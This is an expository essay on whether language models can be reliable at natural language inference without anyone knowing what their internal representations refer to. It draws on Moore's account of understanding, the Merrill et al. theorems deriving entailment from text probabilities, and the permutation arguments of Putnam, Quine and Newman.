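# Whether language models can be reliable in inference tasks without knowing what their representations refer to

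## What does it mean for a model's representations to refer?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts a very large body of human writing well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A model computes only with numbers and has never seen a city, but it can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, as Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside such a program is *about* Paris. The dispute matters in practice because people increasingly rely on conclusions that models draw, and usually nobody can say what the numbers behind those conclusions stand for.

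### Inference tasks

In an inference task, the solver decides what follows from given statements. The most common version in research is natural language inference, in which the solver reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for the relation between them. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs. They showed paid workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for one new caption per label. Their instructions used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

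| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | true whenever the premise is |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | may or may not be true |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | the dogs can't run and sit at once |

Strictly, one statement entails another when the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. The workers applied a looser standard because they could draw on their knowledge of the world, so Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes the three labels as depending on both word meanings and real-world knowledge. People don't always agree on the labels. When Bowman and colleagues gathered five judgments per pair for a tenth of the collection, at least three of the five matched in 98% of cases, but all five in only 58%.

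The couch sentence contradicts the premise only if "the pets" are the two dogs. If they are a neighbour's cats, the label should be neutral. Bowman and colleagues discuss the same problem with a pair in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral otherwise. Likewise, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only when the city is New York. They dealt with this by having both sentences of each pair describe the same photo. The correct label therefore depends partly on what the words refer to, independently of any model.

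Researchers disagree about how well current models do on these collections. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes a pilot study suggesting that the standard collections may no longer challenge leading models. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) cites the opposite view, that such tests still separate stronger models from weaker ones and that models spread their answers over the labels quite differently from people. Even a perfect score would only show that a model makes few errors on sentences like those in the collection.

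### Representations and reference

While a model processes a sentence, each stage of the computation produces long lists of numbers. A *representation* is a pattern in these numbers that carries information the model may use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks from these numbers in Llama-2, a model from Meta, although it had learned from text.

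The words "may use" are there for a reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contains the warning that a mapping between a model's internal states and some fact does not show that the model represents the fact. Models with different designs can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input. (There are ways to check whether a model uses a pattern, for instance by altering it and watching the output.)

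*Reference* is the relation between a word or representation and the thing in the world it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and perhaps some pattern inside Llama-2 does too. *Grounding* is the broader term for whatever connects words or representations to the world beyond text. Philosophers disagree about which of these connections understanding requires. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contrasts internalism, which holds that understanding a word means retrieving the right internal structure, with referentialism, which holds that it means linking the word to a thing in the world, or a sentence to the circumstances that make it true. Whether a model's representations refer depends on two links, one from the word to the pattern and one from the pattern to the thing. Researchers can study the first link entirely inside the model. Most of the argument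 is about the second, which connects the model to the world outside it.

Rhee thinks it is too simple to treat reference as a link between one word and one object. On his account, it is more like a profile, a pattern of describing, distinguishing, accepting corrections and returning to the same topic. But a profile converges on some things and not others, so it still makes sense to ask which ones.

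### Reliability, guarantees and two kinds of ignorance

*Reliability* here means a low error rate over a stated range of cases. A *guarantee* is a reason to expect reliability on untested cases. The two are easy to confuse because a long record of success feels like a guarantee.

Google released BERT in 2018. After extra training on a collection of inferences, models of its generation roughly matched people on unseen sentences from the same collection. Lappin reviews experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell significantly when the test inferences came from elsewhere. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model has learned from, or passed tests on, and the cases it is later given. Today's models are far stronger than BERT, so we can infer little about their failures from its own. But the same limit on test scores as evidence applies to them. BERT was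 reliable over a stated range, and its score gave no reason to expect the same reliability outside that range.

The phrase "without knowing what its representations refer to" has two readings, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. It can mean that the *model* lacks this knowledge, in that nothing in it connects its representations to things, or that the *people assessing the model* can't tell what its representations stand for, whether or not the representations stand for anything.

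Each of these two kinds of ignorance can occur without the other. An engineer knows what the bend of the metal strip in a thermostat stands for, though the thermostat does not. Conversely, a model might have internal patterns that refer to whales and cities while its assessors have no way of finding out. Showing that a model's words refer, say because they inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, resolves the model's ignorance but may leave the assessors' ignorance unchanged.

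### Moore's three views of understanding

In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 51% thought that language models understand language, and only 36% thought that tests using text alone could measure such understanding. Jared Moore quotes these results in his poster for *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, a paper published that year in the *Findings* of EMNLP. The paper tries to clarify what the two sides disagree about and sorts opinion into three views.

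*Understanding-as-mapping* is the view that understanding consists in an absolute mapping between forms (the marks and sounds of a language) and their meanings. Its proponents usually see a strict barrier between humans and machines. Moore attributes this view to John Searle, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Moore rejects the premise that how we use words is separate from what we mean by them, and considers such a mapping neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

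According to *understanding-as-reliability*, an agent understands if another agent can expect it to respond to things in a certain way, whatever goes on inside it. On this view, even a gigantic lookup table with a sensible reply stored for every possible input would understand as well as anyone.

Moore defends *understanding-as-representation*, the view that an agent understands when a sentence or other stimulus produces in it an internal representation similar enough to the one intended. A person who unthinkingly blurts out the right answer has not understood the question. A thermostat forms a representation of the temperature, but not one much like a person's, and Moore is concerned with human-like understanding.

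He relates the last two views by calling reliability necessary for understanding and similar representation sufficient for it. Reliability is necessary because an agent that keeps responding wrongly doesn't understand. It may not be sufficient, because reliable behaviour can have many causes and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one produced it. Similar representation is sufficient because, on his view, understanding consists in having it.

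Put together, these two claims explain why the word "guarantee" turns up later in his paper. If similar representations suffice for understanding, and nothing understands without being reliable, then wherever there are similar representations there is also reliability. The implication doesn't run backwards: from reliable behaviour nothing follows about what is inside. (What follows is also no more than reliability of a human kind. In the collection by Bowman and colleagues, individual annotators chose the consensus label 89% of the time.)

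### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

We don't need to examine one another's brains to check that we've been understood. Moore gives the example of Alisha, who messages Bowen that she is unhappy, and he asks why she isn't happy. She assumes that his representations resemble hers and that he has the same *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learner generalise from its experience in one way rather than another. Until recently this was safe to assume, because only humans could answer even somewhat reliably.

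The three-label inference task relies heavily on the assumption that both sentences refer to the same things. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to abstract writing such as government documents, where there is no photo to show whether two sentences concern the same boat. The researchers expected this to cause trouble among their annotators and were surprised that it mostly didn't. The annotators resolved what the words referred to in much the same way without an explicit set of rules.

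The habit misleads us when we apply it to models. Alisha's exchange could have come from ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that used simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) describes how readily people read meaning into such output even when they know about the rules. Moore's own example is that we can't assume a chatbot has a bias to coo over babies. His poster adds the question of whether the artist slept, given "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The sentence leaves that open, and the poster lists the question among the cases where assuming similar representations fails.

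Rhee argues that we attribute reference to other speakers on the basis of public performance, by how they answer questions and take corrections, and never by inspecting private mental contents. Demanding more of a model therefore looks like a double standard. It isn't quite one, because although performance is the same kind of evidence in both cases, we already know a great deal about people. They have bodies and senses similar to ours, and they grew up among the things their words are about. Given that background, a few good answers are strong evidence that a person's words refer. Without it, the same answers could have been produced in many more ways. Performance is still evidence about models, but we need more of it, or some other kind of evidence, to make up for the missing background.

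### The doubts about scale

Moore granted that a model could in theory be reliable without any special attention to its representations. With enough data and parameters, it should become indistinguishable from a person over a text connection. But extrapolating from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, he calculated that training a model to score perfectly on a range of English tasks would take about 2.59 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and a billion dollars, which he judged infeasible.

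That part of the paper is now out of date. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation of any notable model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 3.6 times Moore's figure. These estimates are rough: Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31 either way, depending on how much is known about a model. Spending is less uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this covers much more than training runs. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. None of this affects Moore's point about representations, which doesn't depend on what training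 costs.

### The argument in four steps

Moore makes this point in two sentences of his conclusion. He writes, "Inference tasks reduce the space of possible entities implied by conventional usage," and then that "we must be assured of what they represent" if we are to guarantee their reliability. Grammatically, "they" could be the tasks or the entities, but the sentence makes most sense if "they" are the language models discussed in the previous paragraph. The "we" is clearer, and it indicates that Moore is concerned with the assessors' ignorance. So does his earlier remark: "Machines will make unknown mistakes unless we can interrogate their representations."

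He does not explain how the two sentences are connected. The following reconstruction uses the logician's notion of an *interpretation*, an assignment of things, or sets of things, to the words of a language.

1. The way people use a word leaves several candidates for what a model's representation of it stands for. Suppose that for "whale" these are all large animals that swim in the sea, all whales, and all whales longer than five metres.
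2. Correct inferences exclude some candidates. A model that consistently infers "a mammal swam past" from "a whale swam past" is not treating sharks as whales, as long as "mammal" keeps its ordinary meaning.
3. More than one candidate remains. If every whale in the test was a big one, "all whales" and "whales longer than five metres" fit the model's answers equally well.
4. The remaining candidates can differ on untested cases. A dwarf sperm whale is under three metres long. "A dwarf sperm whale washed ashore" entails "a whale washed ashore" on one candidate and not on the other.

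Success on the tested inferences therefore gives no guarantee about the rest. Knowing which candidate the representation stands for would close the gap.

Moore's paper directly supports the first step with its claim that the data given to models under-specify our meanings. The second and third are hard to deny because any test is finite. The argument depends most on step 4. If the surviving candidates agreed on every case that ever came up, reliability wouldn't depend on which one was right, and the assessors wouldn't need to know. Step 4 is only that the candidates *can* differ, which is enough to deny a guarantee but doesn't show that a model will go wrong, or how often.

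Van Duijn and colleagues describe a failure in models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. This wrong map agreed with the right one on nearly all ordinary rides and differed on the detours, and the problem has the same structure for sentences. Michael thinks understanding matters for roughly this reason, since a system needs it to generalise correctly to situations it hasn't met.

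The same research also shows when step 4 stops being convincing. A model that learned the board game Othello from randomly generated games passed the coherence tests that a model trained on championship games failed. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because random play probably reaches every part of the game, while experts, like taxi drivers, keep to a small part of what is possible.

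Moore's "must" is also questionable. The reasoning shows that assurance about representations would be one way to get a guarantee, but not that it is the only way. For instance, if a separate program can check every step of a model's proof, a user may have good reason to trust the result without knowing what the model's internal patterns stand for.

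## How do correct inferences narrow down what words can refer to?

Moore gives no worked example of inference tasks reducing the space of possible entities, but a small one makes the claim exact. Suppose a world has three objects and a language has three predicates, "spaniel", "dog" and "cat". An interpretation assigns each predicate the set of objects it is true of. A set of three objects has eight subsets (including the empty one), so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 interpretations. Before anyone accepts or rejects an inference, "spaniel" could be true of any of the objects, and "cat" could be true of exactly the same ones.

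Now suppose a speaker accepts the inference from "this is a spaniel" to "this is a dog", whichever object "this" picks out. This excludes every interpretation that makes some object a spaniel but not a dog, because the inference fails on those interpretations. Each object can be a spaniel or not, a dog or not, and a cat or not, which makes eight combinations. Two of these make the object a spaniel but not a dog, so six remain. Across the three objects, that leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 interpretations.

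| Statement | As a relation between sets | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 512 |
| Spaniels are dogs. | the spaniels lie inside the dogs | 216 |
| No dog is a cat. | the dogs lie inside the non-cats | 64 |
| Not every dog is a spaniel. | the dogs do not lie inside the spaniels | 37 |

"No dog is a cat" works the same way and brings the combinations down to four per object. The last row is the rejected inference from "dog" to "spaniel". Rejecting it requires at least one dog that isn't a spaniel. Of the 64 remaining interpretations, 27 have no such dog, which leaves 37.

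The count treats an inference as the inclusion of one set in another. We can treat whole sentences the same way by using sets of situations instead of sets of objects. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations in which it is true, then x entails y when y's set contains all of x's, and x and y contradict each other when their sets don't overlap.

An inference excludes no further interpretations if it already follows from others that have been accepted. For example, "No spaniel is a cat" is correct, but it follows from the first two statements in the table, so adding it leaves the count of possible interpretations unchanged. The number of test questions a model answers correctly is therefore a poor measure of how far its answers narrow the interpretation, because ten thousand variations on one inference may exclude fewer interpretations than three well-chosen inferences.

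The number of objects in the world also affects how far the statements narrow down the possible interpretations. With three objects, the statements leave 37 interpretations, or 7% of the total. With ten objects, the same statements leave 989,527 out of about 1.07 billion, which is less than 0.1%. Statements can therefore rule out almost all interpretations and still leave a great many.

Several of the 37 interpretations contain no spaniels, so "spaniels are dogs" is true on them only because there is no spaniel that could fail to be a dog. If the speaker also accepts that there is a spaniel, 18 interpretations remain, and if the speaker accepts that there is a cat as well, six remain. On each of these six, one object is a spaniel, another is some other kind of dog, and the third is a cat. The six differ only in which object is which, and no further statement built from these three words and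 logical vocabulary can separate them. The permutation argument in the next section starts from this fact.

This assumes that "no", "not" and "every" keep their ordinary meanings. If "no" were also open to interpretation, "no dog is a cat" would rule out far fewer interpretations of "dog" and "cat".

### Text without labels

Language models learn mostly from text that isn't labelled with which sentences imply which. The text can still contain this information, because what people say next depends on what their last sentence meant. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "I have two cats." The speaker is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but could continue with "One is orange." A model that perfectly predicted which sentences come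 after which would have to reproduce this pattern somehow. The idea of using such patterns as data for a theory of meaning goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954.

In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen turned it into mathematics. Their simplest theorem is about imaginary speakers who know the state of the world and choose each sentence at random, with equal probability, from all the sentences that are true. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

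p(xy) = p(xx).

This follows from comparing the texts xx and xy one possible world at a time. In worlds where x is false, neither text can occur. Where x and y are both true, the speaker is as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x. Where x is true and y is false, xx can occur but xy can't, so p(xx) exceeds p(xy) by the amount these worlds contribute. The two probabilities are equal only if y is true in every world where x is true, which is what it means for x to entail y.

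Let x be "there are at least two cats" and y "there is at least one cat", and add an end-of-text symbol that counts as a sentence and is always true. There are two equally likely worlds, with one cat and with two. In the one-cat world, the speaker has two true options, y and the end symbol, and picks each with probability 1/2. In the two-cat world, x is also true, so the speaker picks each of the three options with probability 1/3.

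| Text begins with | One-cat world | Two-cat world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| x, then x | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| y, then x | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| y, then y | 1/4 | 1/9 | 13/72 |

The first two rows have equal values, so "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat". The reverse inference fails because the values in the last two rows differ, with 1/18 much less than 13/72. Someone who had never seen a cat could work out both answers just from knowing how often these texts occur. An equality here plays the same role as an accepted inference in the earlier count, and an inequality plays the same role as a rejected one.

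### Speakers who are informative and brief

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The random speaker would happily say "there is at least one cat" four times running. A second theorem therefore uses what the literature calls Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described good conversation as giving the listener enough information without saying too much. After saying x in world w, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

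exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)),

where i is the information that y adds for the listener and c is the cost of saying it, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. Writing e for the end-of-text symbol, the theorem states that x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(xe) = p(yy) / p(ye).

The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping after it. A repetition adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the effort of speaking. The left-hand side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If the two ratios match, y adds no information after x either, so x entails y. Subtracting the logarithm of one side from that of the other gives a score that should be zero for entailment and higher otherwise.

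Merrill and colleagues report that the "exactly when" in the 2022 result was slightly too strong, because the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. Roughly, this happens when y is so informative in the few situations where it is true that these make up for the many where it is false. The theorem about random truthful speakers doesn't have this problem, because in that setting no other world can offset one in which x is true and y is false.

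A more general theorem from the same work makes only the very weak assumption that speakers' choice of words depends in some way on entailment. Some pattern in the probabilities then corresponds to entailment, but the formula for extracting it depends on how people actually talk. The theorem doesn't provide that formula or guarantee that a computer could calculate the pattern.

The theorems apply to exact probabilities, but a real corpus only gives estimates. These estimates are poor for long sentences, most of which never occur twice. The 2022 work estimates that detecting entailment between four-word sentences by counting frequencies would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, assuming that English text has about 20 plausible next words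 at any point.

Unlike plain counting, a language model can assign a sensible probability to a sentence it has never seen. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, the researchers compared plain counting with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it. With the same amount of data, the trigram model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better, and sentence length affected it less. The researchers still doubted that the method would work on real models. The score depends on p(yy), and people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can predict ordinary text very well while being badly wrong about repetitions.

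### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues tried it anyway in 2024, using the smallest and largest public versions of six families of language model, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to a Llama-2 with 70 billion. For each premise and hypothesis, they calculated the score only from the probabilities the model gave to the four texts in the formula, without ever asking the model whether the hypothesis followed.

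The sentence pairs came from four standard collections of human-labelled inferences: RTE, MNLI (the collection that includes government documents), WaNLI and ANLI. The researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one category, non-entailment. They also generated simpler pairs to test particular constructions, such as "and" and "or", "all" and "some", numbers, and passives. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair, so guessing would score 50%.

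On the four standard collections, the score detected entailment well above chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. According to the theorem, entailed pairs should score lower, because people avoid saying what already follows, but they scored higher with the models' probabilities. The researchers therefore had to reverse the sign of every term to get a useful test.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the analysis with only entailed and neutral pairs, because contradictions are unlikely continuations on any account and would lower the average for non-entailment. The sign stayed reversed. They also trained a simple statistical model on labelled pairs to weight the four log-probabilities. Its weights broadly followed the reversed pattern, though it gave less weight to the two terms that involve only y. One possible reason is that language models of this type tend to copy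 text they have just seen, and so overestimate p(yy).

Two trends suggest that the signal is not an accident of one dataset. Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test. Detection also improved throughout the training of a single model, Pythia-12b, and rose sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the trends are more informative than the scores.

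However, the original sign worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. This makes some sense, because although "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", hardly anyone would say the second straight after the first.

The reversal weakens the result in one respect that is easy to overlook. The theorem fixed in advance both the direction of the test and the threshold, zero. The reversed test has neither. Merrill and colleagues found its direction by comparing scores with human labels, and the right direction varies from one construction to another. So the models' probabilities do contain information about entailment, but someone who had only the probabilities, and no labels, would not have known how to read it. (A model may still make use of the information itself when it predicts text, whether or not anyone outside can extract it.)

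### Why people say what already follows

The problem most likely lies in the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues tested this assumption on runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news reports, restaurant reviews and a question-and-answer site, looking for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. Two automatic classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed the mistakes by hand. The share of sentences entailed by their context ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. These percentages are small, but they are well above the rate expected of a strictly Gricean speaker, which on a conservative estimate is at most about one sentence in 22,000.

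About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, often for emphasis. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complains at length that a restaurant's oysters were watery and lacked substance, then ends, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." The last sentence adds no information, but a reader expects it at that point.

Merrill and colleagues considered an explanation for each kind. People may repeat themselves because listeners sometimes miss things. If that caused the reversal, a modified test that repeats x several times before y, so that the imaginary listener can't have missed it, should work with the original sign. The modified test detected entailment better than the original test did, but the sign was still reversed, and padding the text with blank spaces produced nearly the same improvement. The extra room for computation therefore probably helped the models more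 than the repetition did.

Their preferred explanation is that a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which hearing x first reduces the cost of processing y. For speakers who take this into account, the score becomes

E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is the original score. If Δ(x, y) is large whenever x entails y, because premises tend to explain their conclusions, it can outweigh the original term and push the score up for entailed pairs. This leads to a prediction. "Olivia lives in Paris" prepares a listener for "Olivia lives in France", and irrelevant sentences in between, such as "James lives in Tokyo", should weaken the effect. In all the models of around 70 billion parameters the score did fall as the researchers added such distractors. Smaller models were inconsistent, and the researchers themselves call the evidence weak.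 They also allow that the reversal might come from systematic errors in the models' probabilities and not from human habits at all.

### What else the probabilities follow

Word association could explain part of the result, since a sentence that follows from another is usually about the same thing, and models assign higher probabilities to related words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adding the word "airplane" before "I wanted to become a..." made BERT more likely to predict "pilot". The paper itself finds that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. This is a problem for any attempt to infer entailment from probabilities, because x entails y only if it is impossible, not merely improbable, for x to be true and y false.

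Relatedness can't be the full explanation, however, because the passive sentences in the 2024 test control for it rather well. Given "Olivia saw Mia", the sentence "Mia was seen" follows and "Olivia was seen" does not. Both repeat one name from the premise and are otherwise identical. The reversed test still distinguished such pairs better than chance, so a model's probabilities must depend on who did what to whom.

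Later work has applied similar reasoning to truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked how a model trained only on unlabelled text could learn to separate true statements from false ones internally, as many models do. They hypothesized that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. In a corpus of news articles, two reported events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the text that follows.

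Ravfogel and colleagues then trained very small models on artificial texts, each containing two facts of the form "subject, attribute". In most texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The models memorised the facts quickly. Much later, a boundary between true and false texts formed in their internal activity, although no text was labelled true or false. The researchers use "true" to mean only the attribute that occurs most often with a given subject. So if most of the training texts had given Rome as the capital of France, the same process would have put Rome on the true side.

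Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, approach the matter from the opposite end and ask how much of a speaker's intended meaning nobody could recover from the words alone. Let M be the meaning, U the utterance and C the context in which someone says it. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once we know the words splits into two parts:

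H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

Uncertainty about what an utterance means, when the context is missing, has two parts. The first is ambiguity that even a listener who was present could not resolve, and it is usually small. The second is the uncertainty that the context would have removed. The larger their sum, the less often even the best system can guess the meaning from the utterance, and more training text does not raise that limit.

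Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines of television subtitles, about a fifth of them with a dropped pronoun, and tried to recover the pronoun from the internal activity of six models. A crude rule, using the pronoun if there is one and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time. Predictions from the models' activity were little better. None exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93%, and the missing information was presumably on the screen.

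This limit is narrower than it may sound. Cheng and Cotterell's framework counts the earlier conversation as part of the context, but their models saw only one line at a time. A chatbot usually also has the preceding messages, which can supply part of what the single line leaves out. Cheng and Cotterell's result is also about what a speaker meant on one occasion, while the 2022 theorems are about which sentences follow from which. Someone can know that "she has chewing gum" entails "someone has chewing gum" without knowing who "she" is.

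### Inclusions without contents

The clearest demonstration that a model can learn relations between meanings from text alone uses an invented language. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) built expressions from T, F, "and", "or" and "not", and trained models from scratch only on equations between expressions of equal value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". No training equation set an expression equal to a bare T or F. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, to tell whether two new expressions had the same value.

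The probe was right 98.8% of the time on a model built like GPT-2, and a more flexible probe reached 100%. Both were at chance on an untrained network. When Wu and colleagues left out seemingly trivial equations of the form "a = a", accuracy fell to about 50%. The model had to learn how the equals sign behaves before it could use the other equations, much as the count of spaniels and dogs depends on fixed meanings for "no" and "every". When they changed the language so that an expression's value could depend on its surroundings, as it often does in English, the simpler probe's accuracy dropped to 79.9%.

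Equality of value is inclusion in both directions, and it isn't enough to determine what expressions refer to. Suppose someone reads T as false and F as true, and also swaps "and" with "or". Every expression then gets the opposite of its usual value, so any two that were equal remain equal. The training equations are therefore true on both readings, and adding more of them couldn't settle which is right. One-way inclusions would settle it, because F entails T only on the usual reading. That fixes everything in a language with only two values to talk about, but not in one with words for spaniels, as the six leftover interpretations showed.

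Whether anything important is then missing depends partly on one's theory of meaning. Wu and colleagues take an inferential view, in which a system understands a language if it can work out how the language's expressions relate, such as which are equivalent. On that view, a complete set of inclusions would be all there is to know. The rival view, denotationalism, requires a mapping from each expression to a representation of its meaning. An impossibility result from 2021, explained in the next section, shows that for some languages a system can't learn even the equivalences from text.

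The distinction matters in practice for Moore's assessors. A complete list of inclusions would show that dwarf sperm whales are whales, so it would settle his kind of worry for every case that someone can put into words. Nobody has such a list for any real model, and deriving one from text would take exact probabilities and a correct theory of how people talk. Even the complete list would give only which meanings include which others, not the meanings themselves. For example, the table of cat probabilities would be exactly the same if both sentences were about whales.

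## Why does this narrowing not guarantee reliability?

The three statements about spaniels, dogs and cats left 37 of the 512 interpretations, and these 37 fall into ten groups. In each of the 37, every object is a spaniel, some other kind of dog, a cat, or none of these. Interpretations in the same group have the same number of objects of each kind and differ only in which objects those are. Interpretations in different groups give different truth values to at least one sentence a speaker could say, such as "there is a cat" or "there are exactly two spaniels". In the world with ten objects, the 989,527 surviving interpretations fall into 220 groups.

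More statements can eliminate groups until one remains, but no statement in these words can separate the members of a group. Correct inferences therefore leave open both the choice between groups (the *finite-evidence gap*) and the choice among the members of one group (the *permutation gap*). Moore's demand to be assured of what the representations stand for does not distinguish between these gaps. Only the finite-evidence gap can lead a model to a wrong inference, although the permutation gap looks worse because no amount of testing closes it.

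### The same truths about different things

We can start with an interpretation in which object 1 is a spaniel, object 2 is another kind of dog and object 3 is a cat, and then exchange objects 1 and 3.

| Word | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| spaniel | {1} | {3} |
| dog | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| cat | {3} | {1} |

Spaniels are still dogs, because {3} lies inside {2, 3}. No dog is a cat, because {2, 3} and {1} don't overlap. Object 2 is still a dog that isn't a spaniel.

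The same thing happens in any language and with any number of objects. A permutation π is a rule that sends each object to an object, so that every object has exactly one object sent to it. To reinterpret the language, we make a word that was true of the objects in a set S true of those in π(S) instead, and we make a name that referred to a refer to π(a). A sentence applying that word to that name was true exactly when a was in S, and is now true exactly when π(a) is in π(S). These conditions are equivalent, so the sentence keeps its truth value. Words for relations work the same way, with pairs of objects in place of single ones. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth of the sentences they join, and "every" and "some" range over all the objects, which are the same objects after the permutation. So every sentence keeps its truth value, and every correct inference stays correct.

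Treating the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true doesn't settle what its words refer to. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to change the referents in "A cat is on a mat" without changing the situations in which it is true. Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. In the remaining situations no cat is on a mat, so Putnam chose referents that are never on one another, including quarks. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations under both interpretations, and Putnam gave a formal proof that such reinterpretations are always available.

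### Rabbits and cherries

W. V. O. Quine raised this worry in 1960, before Putnam's proof, by imagining a linguist translating an unknown language. In the version retold in *Concept Alignment* (2024), a native speaker says "gavagai" and points towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and pointing can't settle which, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the answer helps only if the linguist has already translated "same" correctly. Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable.

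*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares an engineer who wants to know what a machine designates to Quine's linguist, and gives the example of a computer vision system whose label "wolf" designates snow. But this example belongs to the other gap. The system's engineers lacked only the right test, such as a photo of a wolf on grass, whereas in Quine's case no photo would distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

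Putnam extended the problem from one word to a whole language. In the simplest version, according to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, a summary edited by the philosopher Tim Button, all the objects in the world are permuted, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, which holds that even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. If reference is fixed only by the requirement that our theory be true, then some interpretation will always make it true, and the realist can't explain how it could be false. Putnam didn't believe that the reference of his own words was this unsettled.

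Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument needs little mathematics. A consistent theory is true of some collection of things. We can replace each of those things with a different one from any other collection that is large enough, and the theory will be true of that collection too.

### Newman's objection

Lewis traces the idea to the mathematician Max Newman, who in 1928 criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* sets out the theorem Newman relied on: for any structure you choose, the members of any large enough collection stand in some system of relations that has that structure. Suppose all you know about three things is that *some* set of them lies inside a second set, which doesn't overlap a third. That is true of any three teacups, so you have learned little beyond how many things there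 are.

How damaging this objection is depends on what structural knowledge includes. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings. If we know only that some relations have the structure, we know only how many objects there are. If we know the structure of the relations between the objects, and the only thing we don't know is which object is which, we know a great deal. A complete list of correct inferences is this second kind of knowledge.

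The same issue comes up when researchers find structure inside a language model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses an experiment in which words for similar colours produced similar internal activity in BERT and two related models. The match with a standard map of human colour perception was modest but better than chance. Williams warns against concluding from this alone that the models represent colours, because structural correspondences are easy to find. On the accounts he considers, a correspondence matters only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task.

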